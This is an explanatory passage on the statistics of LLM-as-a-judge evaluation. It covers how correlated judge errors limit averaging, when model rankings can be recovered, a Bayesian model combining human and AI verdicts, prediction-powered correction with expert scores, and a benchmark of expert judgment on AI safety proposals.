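An AI judge that disagrees with doctors is not always wrong. Williams and colleagues report that the doctors favoured answers by other clinicians, with an odds ratio of 2.65. That is presumably in comparison with the AI judges, since the doctors' raw scores favoured the models. But *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of published studies, describes judges that clearly erred by inventing flaws in an answer or confusing a patient's old diagnoses with new ones.

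### Why nine judges can be worth fewer than two

Averaging several judges reduces their errors only to the extent that the errors differ. If k judges are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent judges. For nine judges and a correlation of 0.6, that is 9/5.8, or about 1.6.

| Correlation between errors | Three judges are worth | Nine judges are worth | Unlimited judges are worth |
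|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | unlimited |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The Rwandan data give a rough idea of the real correlation between AI judges' errors. Pairs of AI judges had an average rank correlation of 0.51, pairs of doctors 0.37, and mixed pairs only 0.24. If the doctors and the judges have nothing in common except the quality they are trying to measure, that quality accounts for 0.24²/0.37, or 0.16, of the correlation between two judges. The rest comes from shared errors, which have a correlation of about (0.51 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.42. Five such judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones. The true error correlation may be somewhat lower, because the doctors had discussed their larger disagreements, which raised their agreement.

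Williams and colleagues also tested combinations of judges. The plain average of all five judges matched the doctors on only one criterion, fewer than Claude alone. The best weighted average matched them on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen its weights to fit the same doctors' scores, so it would probably do worse with new doctors.

The formula covers only errors that vary from answer to answer. Averaging over more judges does not reduce a constant preference that they all share. Suppose experts on average see no difference between models A and B, while AI judges favour A by 0.3 points. A panel of three experts and nine AI judges will then favour A by 0.225 points on average. The panel's interval may also be narrow, because the nine AI judges resemble each other more than they resemble the experts they are supposed to represent.

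### When the data cannot reveal a judge's errors

A statistical model might be able to estimate and remove the judges' errors using only their scores. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that whether this is possible depends on the number of points on the scoring scale.

With two levels, such as pass and fail, the ranking of the models can be recovered. If a judge passes a share t of good answers and a share f of bad ones, then

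share passed = f + (t − f) × share that are good

As long as the judge passes good answers at a higher rate (t) than bad ones (f), the better model gets the higher pass rate. A judge that passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones would turn true rates of 70% and 60% into 65% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the order is right. This assumes that t and f are the same for every model. If the judge passed 50% of the weaker model's bad answers because of their style, that model would get 68% and rank first.

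When a rating scale has three or more levels, even unlimited data may not determine the order of the models. Here is an invented example with a scale from 1 to 3.

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, judge's scores | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Model B, judge's scores | 30% | 10% | 60% | 2.3 |
| Model B, true quality under the second explanation | 50% | 10% | 40% | 1.9 |

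The judge's scores may all be correct, in which case B is better. Alternatively, the judge may give a 3 to 40% of the answers that deserve a 1, perhaps because they are fluent, and make no other mistakes. Half of B's answers are then bad, A's scores are unaffected, and A is better. Both explanations predict exactly the same scores, but an expert could quickly distinguish them by reading 12 of B's answers that received a 3. Under the second explanation, a third of such answers are bad, so the chance of finding none among 12 is below 1%.

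Without expert scores, the conclusion depends on assumptions about the judge. Vossler and colleagues put those assumptions into a Bayesian prior and tested the resulting 95% intervals for each model's rank. On three of the five benchmarks, the judges were two fairly weak models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. The table gives the share of intervals that contained the true rank.

| Benchmark | Bootstrap | Bayesian, judges treat all models alike | Bayesian, some inconsistency allowed |
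|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 72% | 85% | 85% |
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| TLDR (summaries) | 73% | 92% | 92% |
| MTBench (conversations) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | 54% | 56% | 72% |

The Bayesian intervals did better than the bootstrap, which treats the judges' scores as accurate, but their coverage was still below 95% on four of the five benchmarks. On Omni-MATH, coverage reached 90% only when the prior allowed the judges to be very inconsistent. An evaluator with no expert scores could see that the ranking changed with the prior but could not tell which prior to trust.

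### Modelling human and AI errors together

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, combine verdicts from people and AI judges in one model. For each pair of answers, a rater can choose A, B or a tie. The probabilities of these verdicts are proportional to

exp(θ), exp(−θ) and exp(τ)

where θ is the strength of the preference for A and τ is larger when the pair is hard to separate. Each person has a *confusion matrix*, a three-by-three table of how often that person reports each verdict when the underlying verdict is A, B or a tie. Each AI judge has a *position bias*, β, towards whichever answer comes first. The judge sees every pair in both orders, so its preference is θ + β when A comes first and θ − β when A comes second.

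Showing each pair of answers in both orders separates a judge's preference from its position bias. Suppose a judge's log-odds for A over B are 2.0 when A comes first and −0.4 when A comes second. Then its preference θ is (2.0 − 0.4)/4, or 0.4, and its bias β is (2.0 + 0.4)/4, or 0.6, so the bias is stronger than the preference. Among real judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an estimated β of −2.35, a strong bias toward the second answer, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's was close to zero.

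Zhang and colleagues tested the method on summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated, with GPT-4o mini as the AI judge. They hid one person's verdicts at a time and tried to predict them.

| Evidence used | Experts' verdicts predicted correctly | Crowdworkers' verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| People and AI judge | 65.3% | 42.3% |
| AI judge only | 59.5% | 39.2% |
| People only | 43.7% | 68.9% |

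When only people judged, the five crowdworkers outvoted the three experts. Adding the AI judge reversed this, because it tended to agree with the experts, which led the statistical model to treat the crowdworkers as less reliable. That was useful here, but the method doesn't guarantee it. If an AI judge shared the crowdworkers' preferences, the model would treat the experts as less reliable instead.

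Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the method needs at least two experts and two crowdworkers. They reduced the panel in steps and compared plots of the estimated confusion matrices. With two experts and four crowdworkers, the groups still looked different. With one expert and three crowdworkers, the crowdworkers' habit of calling ties was visible, but the expert's pattern was poorly estimated. With one of each, the two matrices were barely distinguishable. Two experts were enough to show a pattern in these data, but they provide little information about how much experts in general differ.

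On a second dataset, of chatbot conversations with two human verdicts each, the method correctly predicted 71.3% of hidden verdicts, compared with 67.2% for the best alternative, which works out to five more correct predictions out of 122. The model also multiplies the AI judges' probabilities together, which assumes that their errors are independent once θ, τ and the position biases are known. Nine judges that all prefer long answers would therefore count as nine separate pieces of evidence.

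### Correcting a judge with a few expert scores

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023, does not need a model of the judge's errors. The judge scores a large set of N items, and both the judge and the experts score a separate random sample of n items. In its simplest form, the estimated difference between models A and B is

judge's mean difference on the N items + mean of (experts' difference − judge's difference) on the n items

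Suppose the judge puts A ahead by an average of 0.50 points on 2,000 items. On 50 other items, it puts A ahead by 0.55, while the experts put A ahead by 0.20. The corrected estimate of A's lead is 0.50 + (0.20 − 0.55), or 0.15 points. This cancels the judge's bias towards A, however large, provided that the 50 items are a random sample and the judge's version and instructions stay the same. Vossler and colleagues point out that every new model and benchmark needs its own expert scores.

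A weak judge can make this estimate worse than using the experts alone. If the judge's differences vary as much as the experts' and the correlation between them is below 0.5, the correction adds more noise than the extra items remove. The remedy is to multiply the judge's differences by a weight λ in both parts of the formula. With the best λ, the variance is

(σ²/n) × [1 − ρ² × N/(N + n)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the experts' average differences across items and ρ is their correlation with the judge's. As N grows, n expert-scored items become worth n/(1 − ρ²) items, and no more.

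Even this gain applies only to the uncertainty from items. The correction shifts the judge's scores towards the average of the experts on the panel, including their individual preferences. The next table uses the earlier planning example with four experts and 50 items, where the rater part of the variance was 0.0156 and the rest was 0.0104. The calculations assume that the judge can score unlimited further items.

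| Correlation between judge and panel | 50 expert-scored items are worth | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No judge | 50 | 0.161 |
| 0.3 | 55 | 0.158 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 0.153 |
| 0.7 | 98 | 0.145 |
| 0.83 (the highest possible here) | 162 | 0.137 |

The correlation can't exceed about 0.83 in this example because part of the panel's average comes from individual reactions that no judge could predict. A fifth expert scoring the same 50 items, with no AI judge, would reduce the standard error to 0.149. That is lower than unlimited scores from a judge with a correlation of 0.5 would achieve, and 0.5 is about the correlation Sunkavalli found for essays. The correlation may well be lower for the difference between two good answers, which is harder to see than the difference between a good essay and a bad one.

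Sunkavalli's calibration tests show the same limit for individual scores. Without correction, the judges' typical error was 191 points out of 1,000. Adjusting each judge's average with 10 human-scored essays reduced this to 167, but using 100 essays reduced it only to 160. A few human scores can therefore correct most of a judge's general harshness, but they do not make it better at distinguishing stronger essays from weaker ones.

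### A test of expert judgment

An AI judge is likely to help least where experts are scarcest, in work that takes years to learn to assess. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE*, where ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals for AI safety research, discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. A model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

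The best model, Fable 5, chose correctly in 60% of the 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers' scores agreed with the preferred choice in an estimated 77% of cases, based on 85 of those pairs. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible intervals are roughly 50% to 69% for Fable 5 and 66% to 85% for the researchers. Both intervals are probably too narrow because the pairs reuse only 50 proposals.

Fable 5 was also the best of 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing independently, the highest score would have averaged about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5's result was more than luck, since its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and it improved in a second version of the test as well. The other 18 models' scores were close enough to 50% for guessing to explain them.

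The human figure of 77% describes pairs on which experts were likely to agree. Before discussion and filtering, researchers agreed with each other on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. Keeping only confident judgments made after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. For an ordinary pair, there may be no reliable expert verdict for an AI judge to match.

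If an AI judge agrees with experts 60% of the time, and its right and wrong choices are each split evenly between the two options, its choices have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs. With prediction-powered inference, 100 expert choices would then be as informative as 104 without the judge, even with unlimited choices from the judge. If the judge agreed with the experts 77% of the time, they would be as informative as about 141.
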